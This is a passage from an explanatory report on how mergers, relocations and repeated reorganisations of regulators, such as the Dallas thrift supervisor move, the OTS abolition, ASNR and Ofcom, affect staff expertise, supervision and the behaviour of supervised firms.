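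There are good reasons to accept that conclusion. HIH had lost heavily in London and the United States, and claims on liability policies can arrive years after the sale, so part of the damage was probably done before APRA existed. The old insurance commission, with its specialists still in place, had supervised HIH until 1998 under the same outdated Act. According to AILA's *HIH* (2014), HIH's liquidator, Tony McGrath, later said that no outside event had contributed to the failure, but also thought that supervision had been insufficient and that the capital rules of the time took too little account of risk.

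Weak supervision could still have made the collapse more expensive. A team that understood general insurance might have stopped HIH from selling new policies a year or more earlier, which would have left fewer customers holding them when it failed. Nobody can say how much this would have saved. The HIH case is therefore strong evidence that a merger and a move can leave a regulator unable to understand a firm it supervises, but weak evidence that these changes cause firms to fail.

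The Australian Treasury (2003) announced that the merged structure would broadly stay and accepted in principle that a full-time executive group should replace APRA's non-executive board. By 2005, seven years after the merger, APRA was rebuilding its staff with government support and money from the industry, but other employers were still luring away its risk specialists.

### France merges its nuclear regulator with its experts

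France merged two nuclear bodies after much more preparation. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) inspected nuclear plants and decided what their operators could do. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN) did research and gave ASN technical advice. An Act of 21 May 2024 merged ASN and nearly all of IRSN into a single independent regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), with effect from 1 January 2025.

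The government wanted the new body to be ready for a revival of the French nuclear industry, according to its annual report (ASNR, 2026). In a single body, the engineer who assesses a reactor and the official who decides on it can work together from the start, which should save time when applications for new reactors arrive. Supporters in Parliament, however, presented the reform as a way to prevent accidents and played down its administrative side, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

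The trade union confederation CGT opposed the merger, arguing in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN* that the person who makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. An engineer who works for the decision-maker may feel pressure to soften an inconvenient finding. Keeping engineers in a separate institute also makes it easier for outsiders to see when the regulator has departed from their advice.

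Much depends on whether separating oversight from expertise within one organisation can replace keeping them in two. ASNR has introduced some internal separation. In its first year it drew up rules for publishing expert opinions, and its new service for the transport of radioactive materials has one office for oversight and another for expertise, according to ASNR's *Décision n° 2026-DC-051* (2026). However, both offices belong to the same service, which is the arrangement that CGT feared.

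The merger also combined staff with different terms of employment, about 500 civil servants from ASN and 1,600 salaried employees from IRSN. Managers and unions at both bodies signed a consultation agreement at the end of 2023, a year before the merger. It set up a joint commission, and staff representatives sat on the working groups that prepared the new regulator, according to ASN. By contrast, GAO wrote that the US Department of Agriculture had "minimally involved" its employees in the Kansas City move. Unlike that move, the French merger did not force a mass relocation.

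The evidence on staffing since then mostly concerns workload and money. The support departments merged on the first day, and their workload rose significantly in 2025 because they had to set up the new body while redesigning their own organisation. The technical departments spent the first half of that year mainly working out how to identify options for reorganising themselves, and the plan was due to go to staff representatives only in spring 2026, according to ASNR. So more than a year after the merger, some staff still did not know which unit they would end up in.

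In summer 2025, ASNR sent Parliament an estimate of what it would need over five years. The budget for 2026 to 2028 instead cut its running costs by about €30 million out of €135 million and reduced staff numbers from 2027, while the merger was still adding to the workload, as ASNR (2026) complained in a formal opinion. ASNR had 325 inspectors in 2025 (ASNR, 2025), but that figure alone does not show whether experienced people are staying. A loss of expertise in the next few years would be hard to attribute to the merger alone, because the budget cuts came before the merger was complete.

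### Repeated reorganisation

Suppose the invented agency of 100 examiners fills every vacancy immediately, but the government reorganises it again in Year 2 and another 32 examiners resign. In Year 3 it has only 28 fully trained examiners, and its capacity is 64 instead of the 82 it would have had without the second reorganisation. The second reorganisation reduces capacity by 18 in its first year, just as the first did, but it leaves the agency with a capacity of 64 rather than 70 because the people hired after the first are still in training.

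Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, is a good place to look for such effects because its governments reorganise often. Kleizen reports that the government of 2014 to 2019 announced mergers for 32 organisations. The next government announced major changes for 19, some of which had only just emerged from the previous round. One department had been through two mergers in four years and was about to start a third.

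Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, compared 45 Flemish public bodies. They had a database of changes to each body's structure since 1980, and a 2013 survey in which the head of each body rated how well four words or phrases described its culture: innovation, risk taking, willingness to experiment and creativity. The researchers turned the ratings into an index from 0 to 1. They gave each reform a strength of 3 (for example, absorbing another body), 2 (such as a change of legal status) or 1 (such as a new name), and added up a reform score for each body:

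Score = Σ (strength ÷ (2013 − year of reform))²

Wynen and colleagues then divided each score by the average. Before this division, a body that absorbed another in 2011 scores (3 ÷ 2)² = 2.25. Absorbing others in 2008 and 2003 as well would add only 0.36 and 0.09. The score therefore depends much more on how recent the last big reform was than on how many there have been, which is awkward for a study of repeated reform. They also tried a simple count of reforms and reported that the results did not differ significantly.

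Bodies with higher reform scores had less innovative cultures. Each extra point was associated with a score 0.0138 lower on the culture index, which averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.135. A body one standard deviation higher on the reform score would therefore be about 0.04 lower on culture, or 0.3 of a standard deviation. This difference is modest and was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The reform score and control variables such as size and age together explained 12% of the variation between bodies. A few bodies had reform scores far above the rest, with a maximum of 16 against an average of about 1, so they may account for much of the result.

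Wynen and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and that a single survey cannot establish whether reorganisation or low innovation came first. Governments may reorganise the least innovative bodies more often, but the researchers thought this unlikely to explain the result because many Flemish reforms had political causes or followed management fashions. The study's relevance to oversight is also limited because an agency head's opinion of the agency's culture is a poor measure of its expertise.

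*De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties* (Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues, 2021) reports a Norwegian study of 1,077 employees in 40 state organisations, in which people whose organisations had been through more reforms were more likely to keep problems and proposals to themselves. If an inspector notices something odd at a reactor and doesn't mention it, the regulator gets little more from that inspector's expertise than if the inspector had resigned. In *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?*, Wynen, Kleizen and Verhoest (2019) followed organisations over time and found that intense sequences of reform raised absence from work disproportionately.

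Kleizen also interviewed 15 senior managers in Flanders. The most trouble came in five cases where politicians imposed radical changes that broke with the organisation's earlier direction. One manager had led a merger of two service-delivery units, one of which had a strong culture. Staff turnover there rose, and two years later most employees still identified with the old organisations. Managers who had designed or helped to shape a change were much more positive, though they may have been judging their own work kindly. Kleizen does not argue against reorganisation as such.

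Results from Denmark suggest that the harm is avoidable. *The Causal Effect of Profound Organizational Change* tracked the health of public employees through a national reform that merged municipalities. Because the reform came from outside the municipalities, its effects are easier to separate from problems that individual workplaces already had. The reform did little harm to health where employees had little fear of losing their jobs, though people from very small municipalities took slightly more long-term sick leave. If that pattern holds for regulators, job guarantees like the one Congress gave the thrift examiners could preserve more expertise than recruiting replacements after staff resign.

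## What happens to inspections and to the firms inspected

When a regulator loses experienced staff, the public suffers only if the firms those staff watched change their behaviour. Economists have looked for such changes in American banking, using difference-in-differences to compare banks whose supervisor was reorganised with similar banks under another supervisor. They have studied one supervisor that moved to another city, one that Congress abolished, and the closure of supervisors' local offices.

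### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's thrifts on behalf of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in Washington. The bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, had been in Little Rock since 1932. Texans had campaigned to move it to Dallas since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress resisted until Senator John McClellan's death in 1977 reduced their influence. The Board approved the move in 1983. The main argument for Dallas was that its airport would make it easier for officials to visit thrifts.

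The bank moved that September, a few months after the approval, and offered its employees meagre relocation packages. Its president, Joseph Settle, had warned the Board's chairman that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market". Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including the chief (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*). Nine of the eleven who moved were clerical or administrative staff. The other two, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, were supervisory agents, who visited thrifts, judged whether they were sound and told their boards what to fix. They split the district's 550,000 square miles along the Red River and had nearly 500 thrifts to watch between them. Later in the savings-and-loan crisis, the normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

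Examiners, who checked the thrifts' books, worked for Washington rather than the regional bank, and fewer of them left immediately, but the move disrupted their work too. In the following year the number of examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the ninth district and held steady nationally, according to a later version of the study by Kandrac and Schlusche (2018). Most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, instead of the usual several days. Rebuilding was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff cuts at the end of 1983 and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners. In the 1984 fiscal year 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. The number of examinations did not recover until 1986.

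Thrifts had traditionally lent to home buyers. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 gave them much more freedom to lend on commercial property, finance land development and construction, and invest in subsidiaries that could do things a thrift could not, such as building houses. Few thrift managers knew these businesses. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the three kinds of investment as a combined share of each thrift's assets, and compared the ninth district with the rest of the country from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They used only federally chartered thrifts, about 170 of them in the district, because these followed the same federal rules everywhere.

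In the year before the move, the risky share of assets followed the same trend in the ninth district as elsewhere. It averaged 9.8% in the district at the end of 1982. Averaged over the whole period after the move, the rise was about 5 percentage points larger than in other districts, or 3.3 to 3.6 points larger once Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences in local economies and in the thrifts' finances. The gap widened over time and passed 7 points at the end of 1985, the figure that Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) gives.

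The extra five points mattered because thrifts had very little capital to absorb losses. For a thrift with $100 million in assets, they meant an extra $5 million in a kind of investment that often went bad. By the mid-1980s the average thrift's net worth was about 3.5% of its assets as regulators measured it, and less than 1% excluding intangible items. With average capital, the $100 million thrift would therefore have had less than $1 million of tangible net worth, and losing a fifth of the extra $5 million would have wiped that out.

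The ninth district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios improved by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, but Kandrac and Schlusche traced the improvement to items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which thrifts could count as capital at the time. Without those items, capital fell by about one percentage point of assets compared with thrifts in other districts, so an official in Washington who looked only at the reported ratio would have wrongly thought that the district was getting safer.

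At the beginning of 1986 the Board's chairman asked the other districts for help, and ten of the eleven agreed to lend staff. San Francisco did not, because California's thrifts were in trouble too. About 250 supervisors and examiners spent six weeks in the ninth district. For many thrifts it was the first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and officials sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

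The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visiting examiners arrived, even though they had no previous knowledge of the thrifts. Tacit knowledge would probably have made them more effective, but competent examiners seem to have been enough to stop the increase without it. The timing is not conclusive, because oil prices collapsed in early 1986, which would have discouraged new property lending in Texas whoever was examining the thrifts.

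### Oil, Texas and the commercial banks

Oil is also the obvious alternative explanation for the rise in risky lending. Oil money had fed a property boom in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1980s, and thrifts there might have rushed into commercial property whether or not they were supervised. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this explanation in several ways.

Arkansas was in the ninth district and neighbouring Missouri was in another, and neither state produced much oil. The risky share rose about 5 percentage points more in Arkansas than in Missouri, after the usual adjustments. It also rose 3 to 4 points more in the ninth district than in five other states that depended heavily on oil, including Oklahoma and Wyoming, although this estimate is less precise. Within the district, Texan thrifts did not increase their risks more than the others, so the Texas boom alone cannot explain the result.

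The most persuasive check is a comparison with commercial banks, which could make the same kinds of loan as thrifts but had different supervisors, who had not moved. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with two commercial banks in the same district that resembled it in size, capital, deposits and mortgage lending. If cheap land or eager developers had caused the rise, it should have appeared at these commercial banks too. They showed no statistically significant increase compared with similar banks elsewhere.

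Financial weakness does not seem to explain the increase in risk, because thrifts with high and low net worth behaved about the same. Many of the district's thrifts were close to insolvency, and the owners of a nearly worthless thrift have little to lose from a long shot, since deposit insurance covers most of the losses. If that had been the cause, the weakest thrifts should have increased their risks most. The move was also a good test because it had nothing to do with how the thrifts were doing. The district's thrifts had no clear preference for or against it when government auditors asked them.

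### What the failures cost

The effect on failures is harder to measure. Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts outside the district to estimate how much each kind of risky investment raised the odds of failure between 1983 and 1990, then applied those estimates to the extra risks that ninth-district thrifts had taken. They estimated that these risks raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, on a base of 26%, which meant roughly 24 additional failures. At the district's average cost per failure, these would have cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

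Kandrac and Schlusche call part of this calculation naive, and the total is only a rough guide. Five per cent of 170 federally chartered thrifts is eight or nine, so the 24 failures seem to include state-chartered thrifts, whose behaviour the study did not measure. The average cost per failure is $225 million, although the district's federally chartered thrifts averaged only $126 million in assets at the end of 1982. A few very large failures probably raise the average cost.

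The evidence that each failure cost more is stronger. Weighted by size, failed thrifts in the Dallas district cost the insurance fund 81% of their assets, compared with 36% in Topeka, the next most expensive district. Arkansas had the highest costs of any state on this measure, which again counts against oil as the explanation. Failed commercial banks in the Dallas district ranked only seventh in cost among the twelve districts.

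Thrifts that failed in the district had more bad assets, so the banks that acquired them took fewer of their assets and left more with the insurance fund. The failed thrifts also stayed open too long. A year before they failed, their odds of already being below the minimum capital requirement were about three times those of failed thrifts elsewhere. An insolvent thrift that stays open can keep lending and losing money at the insurer's expense. Too few thrifts failed before 1983 to provide a baseline, so this part of the study compares districts only after the move and is weaker evidence of cause than the results on lending.

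### Thrifts under a stricter supervisor

When the Office of Thrift Supervision lost its powers on 21 July 2011, 649 thrifts went to the OCC and 59 to the FDIC. Granja and Leuz compared these thrifts with commercial banks, whose supervisors stayed the same, to measure how much stricter supervision became.

The study first examined how thrifts accounted for bad loans. When a borrower stops paying, a bank should classify the loan as nonperforming, set money aside for the expected loss (a provision) and eventually write off what it cannot recover (a charge-off). Provisions reduce profits, so managers are tempted to delay them in the hope that the borrower recovers, and a lenient supervisor lets them. The old thrift supervisor had gone further at IndyMac and another large thrift, BankUnited, where it allowed and even directed the backdating of capital payments so that the two thrifts would still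 count as well capitalised.

After the transfer, provisions, nonperforming loans and charge-offs at the former OTS thrifts all rose relative to commercial banks, by 20% to 30% of their usual levels. The increases came immediately and were largely over by the start of 2013. This suggests the new supervisors made thrifts report old losses, since newly failing loans would have raised the figures more gradually and for longer. One thrift holding company, Bank Financial, told investors that the OCC's practices would make it harder to renew certain loans even when the borrowers were still paying. The increases were also larger where the OTS's regional offices had been more lenient.

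The transfer raised the chance that a former OTS thrift would receive a formal enforcement action in a given quarter by 0.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.7% for banks. The orders were also longer, and more of them required thrifts to collect better information on borrowers, monitor collateral and improve their systems for rating risk. Granja and Leuz checked whether the new supervisors were simply dealing with worse thrifts, and found new demands even at thrifts that had already received an order from the OTS.

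The thrifts changed their managers as well. At listed thrifts, executive directors became four percentage points more likely to leave in a given year, when about 8% of executives left in an ordinary year. Turnover on their boards also increased. Their use of formal credit-risk models rose by about eight percentage points, but Granja and Leuz inferred this from the wording of annual reports, and a thrift might start writing about risk models without using them much.

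Thrifts could have left the OCC by changing their charters, since American banks have some choice of supervisor, but few did. Of the 649 thrifts that went to the OCC, 39 moved to another supervisor in the first year and 49 more over the next few years. This suggests that most did not expect other supervisors to be much more lenient.

### Lending after the transfer

Former OTS thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% compared with other banks, although stricter supervision could have reduced it. A bank that recognises its losses has less capital, and it may make fewer new loans to protect what is left.

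Granja and Leuz measured this with data on new small-business loans by bank, county and year from 2005 to 2015, which cover banks with more than $1 billion in assets. They compared thrifts with commercial banks lending in the same county in the same year, so a local boom would have affected both. Lending by the two groups followed similar trends before 2011. The result also held when they left out the four largest banks, which had pulled back from small-business lending after the financial crisis and might have made thrifts' lending look high by comparison.

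Average small-business lending by thrifts rose after the transfer, but strong and weak thrifts responded differently. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and supervisors often express it as a percentage of assets weighted for risk. Thrifts with a ratio below 10% cut their small-business lending substantially, those between 10% and 12.5% cut it a little, and those above 12.5% increased it. Weak thrifts therefore behaved as the usual theory predicts. The average rose because, by 2011, most of the thrifts that had survived the financial crisis had enough capital to absorb the newly recognised losses.

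Spare capital explains why strong thrifts did not cut lending, but not why they lent more. Granja and Leuz think that the new supervisors pushed complacent managers to get better at assessing borrowers, which matters for small-business lending because small businesses are hard to assess. They found that the rise was concentrated in thrifts that replaced executives, had high board turnover or adopted risk models. This is suggestive, but a thrift that already planned to expand might have hired new managers for that purpose.

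Another possibility is that the OCC preferred the kind of bank it knew. Thrifts held about 40% of their assets in home mortgages, and the OCC was used to commercial banks with more business loans. Granja and Leuz found some support for this, because the rise in lending came mainly from thrifts whose local OCC office supervised banks with very different portfolios. However, thrifts' retreat from mortgages did not account for the growth in business lending when they included both in the same analysis.

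The new loans do not seem to have been reckless. Defaults on the thrifts' business loans jumped after the transfer, as old problems came to light, then fell to about the level of commercial banks from 2015 onwards. Thrifts also lowered their advertised rates on a common type of business loan by about a quarter of a percentage point relative to other banks, which would be surprising if they were seeking riskier customers. The data do not identify individual borrowers, so they cannot show directly whether borrowers were safer or riskier than before.

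### When the local office closes

A supervisor can also reorganise by closing local offices, without changing its staff numbers or rules. The OCC supervises national banks from its Washington headquarters and more than 60 field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) traces the locations of these offices over three decades. The three researchers collected the locations by hand from the OCC's old internal telephone directories, as they explained in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

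The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby lost business and had room to absorb its work, so the closures had little to do with the health of the banks that the small office supervised. Banks that lost their office let their capital ratios fall by 3.7% compared with unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area. A bank with capital of 8% of assets, for example, would have gone down to about 7.7%. The ratios fell mostly because the banks paid out cash, with dividends rising 10% more than at other banks, rather than because of losses. The effect appeared about a year after the closure and lasted more than four years.

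Banks that lost their local office were also more likely to fail two to three years later. This is the least certain finding, because it is significant only at the 10% level in the strictest comparison. Other checks are reassuring. When the OCC opened an office, nearby banks increased their capital by a similar amount, and state-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, did not react to closures. Gopalan and colleagues add in the published version (2021) that affected banks lent more than similar banks.

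Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, studied office closures at the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve between 2002 and 2013. They looked at community banks, which examiners visit, unlike the largest banks, where examiners work on the premises. After a regulatory office closed, the banks it had supervised increased their lending by 6% to 10%, with more of it in risky categories such as commercial property. They also set aside less money for losses, and did so later. Banks whose regulatory office had closed before the financial crisis were more likely to fail in 2008 and 2009.

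Banks became riskier when their examiners moved farther away, and the effect grew with the distance to the new office. If examiners who live near a bank become too friendly with its managers, as the argument about regulatory capture holds, the move should have made the banks safer. Local examiners may be friendlier, but they also hear which developers are in trouble and which bank managers have stopped returning calls. Lim and colleagues also found that small banks earned lower returns for the risks they took after the local examiners' office closed, which may mean that the examiners had been giving them useful advice.

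### The same rules under different supervisors

Granja and Leuz had to infer that the OCC was stricter from what happened to thrifts after the transfer. An earlier study by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) compared strict and lenient supervisors at the same bank. State-chartered banks in the US have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two take turns examining the bank on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the supervisors choose whose turn it is. If a bank gets a worse assessment each time the federal team comes, the bank's own condition is unlikely to be the cause.

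State supervisors applied the same rules more leniently than federal supervisors did. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to incentives, arguing, according to Lim and colleagues, that state officials care more about the local economy. A state official who forces a bank to write off loans to local farmers may have to answer to those farmers' representatives. Banks took corrective action when the stricter federal supervisor arrived, and Kandrac and Schlusche describe them as putting it off until then.

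Rotation shows how quickly a change of supervisor can alter a bank's behaviour, but not the long-term effects, because the lenient supervisor always comes back. The thrifts' transfer in 2011 was permanent, so managers had a reason to make changes that take years to bring benefits, such as hiring new executives and learning to assess small businesses.

When a government transfers a regulator's mandate, a savings clause can carry over every regulation word for word, but firms may still face much tougher or much softer supervision, depending on the habits and incentives of the body that takes over.

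### Why the results differ

After the move to Dallas, thrifts took more risks. After the OTS closed, they admitted their losses and improved their management. The reorganisations did different things to supervision itself:

| Reorganisation | Effect on supervision | Lending or growth | Signs of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from Little Rock to Dallas, 1983 (Kandrac and Schlusche) | Most supervisors resigned | Assets grew 15–21% faster | More risky property investment; costlier failures |
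| Abolition of the OTS, 2011 (Granja and Leuz) | Thrifts went to stricter, established bodies | Small-business lending up about 10% | Loan losses jumped, then returned to normal |
| OCC field offices closed, 1984–2014 (Gopalan and colleagues) | Same supervisor, farther away | Lending rose | Capital fell 3.7%; more failures after two to three years |
| Offices closed at three supervisors, 2002–2013 (Lim and colleagues) | Same supervisor, farther away | Lending up 6–10% | More failures in 2008–09 |

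Lending or growth increased in every row, so an increase is little help in judging whether a reorganisation did harm. A 10% rise in lending could come from better-run banks or from unsupervised ones. Telling which requires knowing whether banks recognise their losses promptly and how many later fail, and the failures take years to appear.

In 1983 the rules stayed the same, but hardly anyone was left to apply them. The government gave staff a few months' notice and little money to move, and the organisation had no other supervisors in the region to take over. For the 2011 reorganisation, Congress gave a year's notice and protected employees' jobs, and the thrifts passed to agencies that already supervised thousands of banks. The OCC and the OTS carried out joint examinations earlier in 2011, and the OCC then took on 674 OTS staff and trained them in its own procedures. Some of the examiners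 who enforced the stricter rules had presumably enforced the looser ones a few months before. This suggests that the OTS's leniency came largely from its policies and leaders, but the OCC's own examiners also worked on the former OTS thrifts, and the two groups cannot be separated in the data.

Timing also mattered. Thrifts in 1983 had almost no capital and had just gained permission to enter risky new businesses, so they had the motive and the means to exploit weak supervision. Thrifts in 2011 had mostly recovered from the crisis. If the OTS had closed at the end of 2008, many more of them would have been in the weakly capitalised group that cut lending, and lending might have fallen on average.

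Firms can also move to a weaker supervisor without any loss of examiners. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its charter in 2006 so that the OTS would supervise it, and two years later Bank of America had to rescue it. Because Countrywide chose its supervisor, we cannot tell from its troubles what the change itself caused. But the evidence from state and federal examiners gives good reason to expect that a government-imposed transfer to a lenient body would do harm, even if it went smoothly for the staff.

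### The OCC's reorganisation in 2025

The OCC has since reorganised its supervision twice in one year. In April 2025 it announced that it would merge its large-bank supervision unit with the one for midsize and community banks on 2 June (OCC, 2025). It wanted examiners to share expertise more easily and to have better career prospects. Two of its most senior officials, who had 80 years of public service between them, were to retire in May.

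In September the OCC announced that it would replace the merged unit with three new units from 1 October. The first supervises banks with more than $500 billion in assets and banks with foreign parents, the second supervises banks with $30 billion to $500 billion, and the third supervises community banks with less than $30 billion. The merged unit had lasted four months. American Banker's *OCC reverts to tiered bank supervision, reversing earlier move* reported that the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group, had objected to the merger because small and large banks have very different business models and risks. The group welcomed the new structure.

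The effects on banks are not yet known. There is reason to expect them to be small, since the OCC did not move its examiners to another city or hand its banks to another agency, and the head of the merged unit stayed on to run the unit for large banks. But many examiners' reporting lines changed twice in four months, and the OCC lost some very experienced managers. After past field office closures, banks took about a year to reduce their capital and two to three years to start failing more often. If the 2025 changes had a similar effect, it would begin to show in banks' accounts during 2026 and in failures only in 2027 or 2028.

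Even then, the effect of the OCC's reorganisation will be difficult to isolate. The reorganisation covered all the banks that the OCC supervises, so economists would have to compare them with banks under the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. But the FDIC lost 20% of its own staff in 2025, according to its inspector general (American Banker, *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*), and it planned further cuts for 2026. If FDIC-supervised banks start taking more risks as a result, the comparison will make the OCC's reorganisation look better than it was.

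## What merging regulators costs and gains

The OCC could undo its merger after four months because it had merged only two of its own units. Merging whole regulators usually takes an Act of Parliament or Congress and years of preparation, and reversing the merger takes just as long.

A merged regulator can move an economist from a telephone case to a railway case without negotiating a secondment. It can also see the whole of a market that technology has joined, such as television watched on mobile phones. Firms should get fewer contradictory instructions. The usual objections are that an industry that once had its own regulator becomes one department among many, that staff bring different habits from their old employers, and that managers spend the first years on pay scales and computer systems.

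### Five regulators become Ofcom

In December 2000 the British government proposed a single regulator for telephones, broadcasting and the radio spectrum. It would replace five bodies, ranging from the Broadcasting Standards Commission, with 21 staff, to the Radiocommunications Agency, which managed the spectrum and had 580 staff, more than the other four combined. Some of their work overlapped. For example, both the telecoms and television regulators had an interest in the technology that restricts a channel to paying viewers.

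Preparations for Ofcom took three years, according to the National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006). In March 2002 Parliament passed a short Act that established Ofcom as a legal body, which could spend money and appoint leaders but had no regulatory powers. This allowed planning to continue while Parliament debated the main law. At first nobody was clearly in charge. The heads of the old regulators took turns chairing a steering group, and consultants on a £4.5 million contract designed the new organisation down to its job descriptions. When Ofcom's first chief executive, Stephen Carter, started in 2003, he reopened much of that work. He also dropped the July 2003 opening date as unrealistic and chose 29 December.

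Ofcom began some policy work in September, so it had dealt with the merger of the television companies Carlton and Granada before it opened. On its first day it kept 45 of its predecessors' 70 computer systems and left combining them until later. Running them separately cost more but reduced the risk of interrupting licensing and investigations.

The old regulators had 1,152 staff at the handover. Ofcom wanted 880 staff, took 737 from the old regulators, and filled other posts from industry, consultancies and elsewhere in government. There was no time for open competition below senior level, so managers matched people to jobs using personnel records that were often unreliable. Ofcom's budget for 2004–05 allowed for 822 staff, 28% fewer than at the handover, but the wage bill fell by only about 8% because Ofcom paid more to attract people with policy skills. It is unclear whether the 400 or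 so who did not transfer were the people Ofcom most needed, because the auditors could find no figures on staff turnover at the old regulators.

Routine work slowed after the merger. In its last full year, the Radiocommunications Agency processed every licence in one common category on time. Ofcom processed 80% on time in its first three months and 82% in the following year. Investigations of radio interference were hardly affected, and inspectors still met their target in at least 98% of cases that affected safety.

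The auditors also interviewed 19 companies and associations. Most thought Ofcom was more capable than its predecessors and took a more consistent view across the sector. One remarked that even people who had worked at the old telecoms regulator seemed to perform better at Ofcom. But a radio company that used to have access to the top of its regulator complained that radio was now "a small area in a much bigger pool". Opinions were mixed on whether the burden of regulation had fallen, partly because firms had to respond to four big policy reviews that Ofcom launched in its first year.

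Several companies credited the merger with Ofcom's best-known early decision, which gave rival firms access to the lines between BT's exchanges and people's homes. The merger probably doesn't deserve all the credit. The old telecoms regulator already regulated BT, so a new law and more ambitious leaders may explain the decision equally well. Household spending on a standard set of communications services fell from £91 a month in 2003 to £76 in 2005, but prices had been falling before Ofcom opened.

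### When the merger paid for itself

The government's impact assessment quantified only £5 million of preparatory costs. The auditors found costs of £79.3 million, including a £56.8 million government loan that licence-holders had to repay and £18.5 million for empty offices. They thought the true total was higher because nobody had recorded the time staff spent winding down the old bodies. Edward Leigh, the MP who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, concluded that mergers were "both hard work and costly", according to Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006).

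The auditors' figures allow a rough estimate of how long the merger would take to pay for itself, though the auditors did not calculate this. They projected what the five regulators would have cost had they carried on, and added the cost of Ofcom's new duties and its extra tax bill to make the comparison fair.

| Year | Five regulators (projected) | Ofcom | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | £139m | £122m | £17m |
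| 2005–06 | £142m | £129m | £13m |
| 2006–07 (forecast) | £146m | £130m | £16m |

The saving averages about £15 million a year, so the merger would recover its £79.3 million cost in a little over five years, early in 2009. That saving excludes value added tax, which three of the old regulators could reclaim but Ofcom could not because of its legal form. The tax cost Ofcom about £8 million a year. The Treasury receives that money, so the public finances as a whole are unaffected, but the firms and departments that fund Ofcom have to pay it. For them, the saving was about £7 million a year and the payback time about eleven years.

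The savings lasted. According to the National Audit Office's *Ofcom* (2010), Ofcom spent 27% less in real terms than its predecessors, excluding its additional duties. But its largest efficiency measures had saved about 3% a year, roughly what the government expected of every department, merged or not. The auditors could not judge whether Ofcom was good value for money because it had never clearly stated its intended results. And 44% of the firms and groups they surveyed thought it acted too slowly after consulting them, which Ofcom blamed on the risk of appeals.

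Other merged British regulators also opened before they were ready. Three equality commissions became the Equality and Human Rights Commission in October 2007, at a cost of nearly £40 million. The old commissions paid £11 million in severance to 185 employees, and the new one had little say over who could leave. It opened 140 people short, with 10 of its 25 director posts filled. It then paid £0.3 million to bring back seven of the people who had left as consultants, on top of the £0.6 million they had already received. Ofcom had faced a similarly ambitious opening date and postponed it.

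### The price of lost working time

The National Audit Office estimated that 51 reorganisations, including the one that created the Equality and Human Rights Commission, cost £780 million in total, or about £15 million each. Public bodies reported £550 million of this. Many of them listed activities without giving a cost, so the auditors sorted the reorganisations into ten types and estimated the remaining £230 million from similar cases. Staff costs made up 41% of the total, mostly for redundancy payments and for raising some people's pay to match that of their new colleagues. Mergers of several bodies typically cost more than £25 million.

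The Treasury normally gives no extra money for a reorganisation, so a regulator has to pay for new signs and severance from the same budget as its inspectors, though Ofcom was able to use a loan.

A third of the bodies the auditors surveyed reported a temporary fall in productivity during a reorganisation, but the auditors did not estimate what the lost work cost. In 2019 the Institute for Government estimated that a new department costs about £15 million to set up in its first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. Those figures give some idea of what closing its technology department in 2026 may have cost Britain.

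The usual way to price lost output is to multiply the pay bill by the share of working time lost and by how long the loss lasts. A department with 3,000 staff who cost £60,000 each a year has an annual pay bill of £180 million. If it works a tenth below normal for a year, the loss is £18 million, and if it works a fifth below, £36 million. Few departments measure their output well enough to tell a tenth from a fifth, so the estimate depends mainly on what managers remember or researchers assume.

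Even a good estimate of this kind probably understates the cost to a regulator, because it values an examiner's lost day at the examiner's salary. The examinations that Texan thrifts did not receive in 1984 would have cost very little compared with the losses that followed.

### The Dutch merger

The Netherlands merged its regulators mainly to make the state smaller. On 1 April 2013 it combined the competition authority, the post and telecoms regulator and the consumer authority into the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). The competition authority already included the energy and transport regulators (Dutch government note to the OECD, 2014), so the new body covered most markets outside finance. Spain merged its competition and sector regulators the same year.

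KWINK groep's *Evaluatieonderzoek ACM* (2015) evaluated ACM's first two years for the Dutch economics ministry. The consultants interviewed more than 50 outsiders and surveyed 105 companies, trade bodies and experts. They found that the merger and a law simplifying ACM's procedures had together saved the planned €5.38 million a year, about 8% of the three merged regulators' combined budget.

Some of these savings would have happened without the merger. Before the three bodies merged, the cabinet had ordered them to save €7.4 million by 2015, so the merger mostly helped them absorb that cut and released little money for extra supervision. ACM also gave up six floors of offices, two because of the merger and four because it introduced flexible working.

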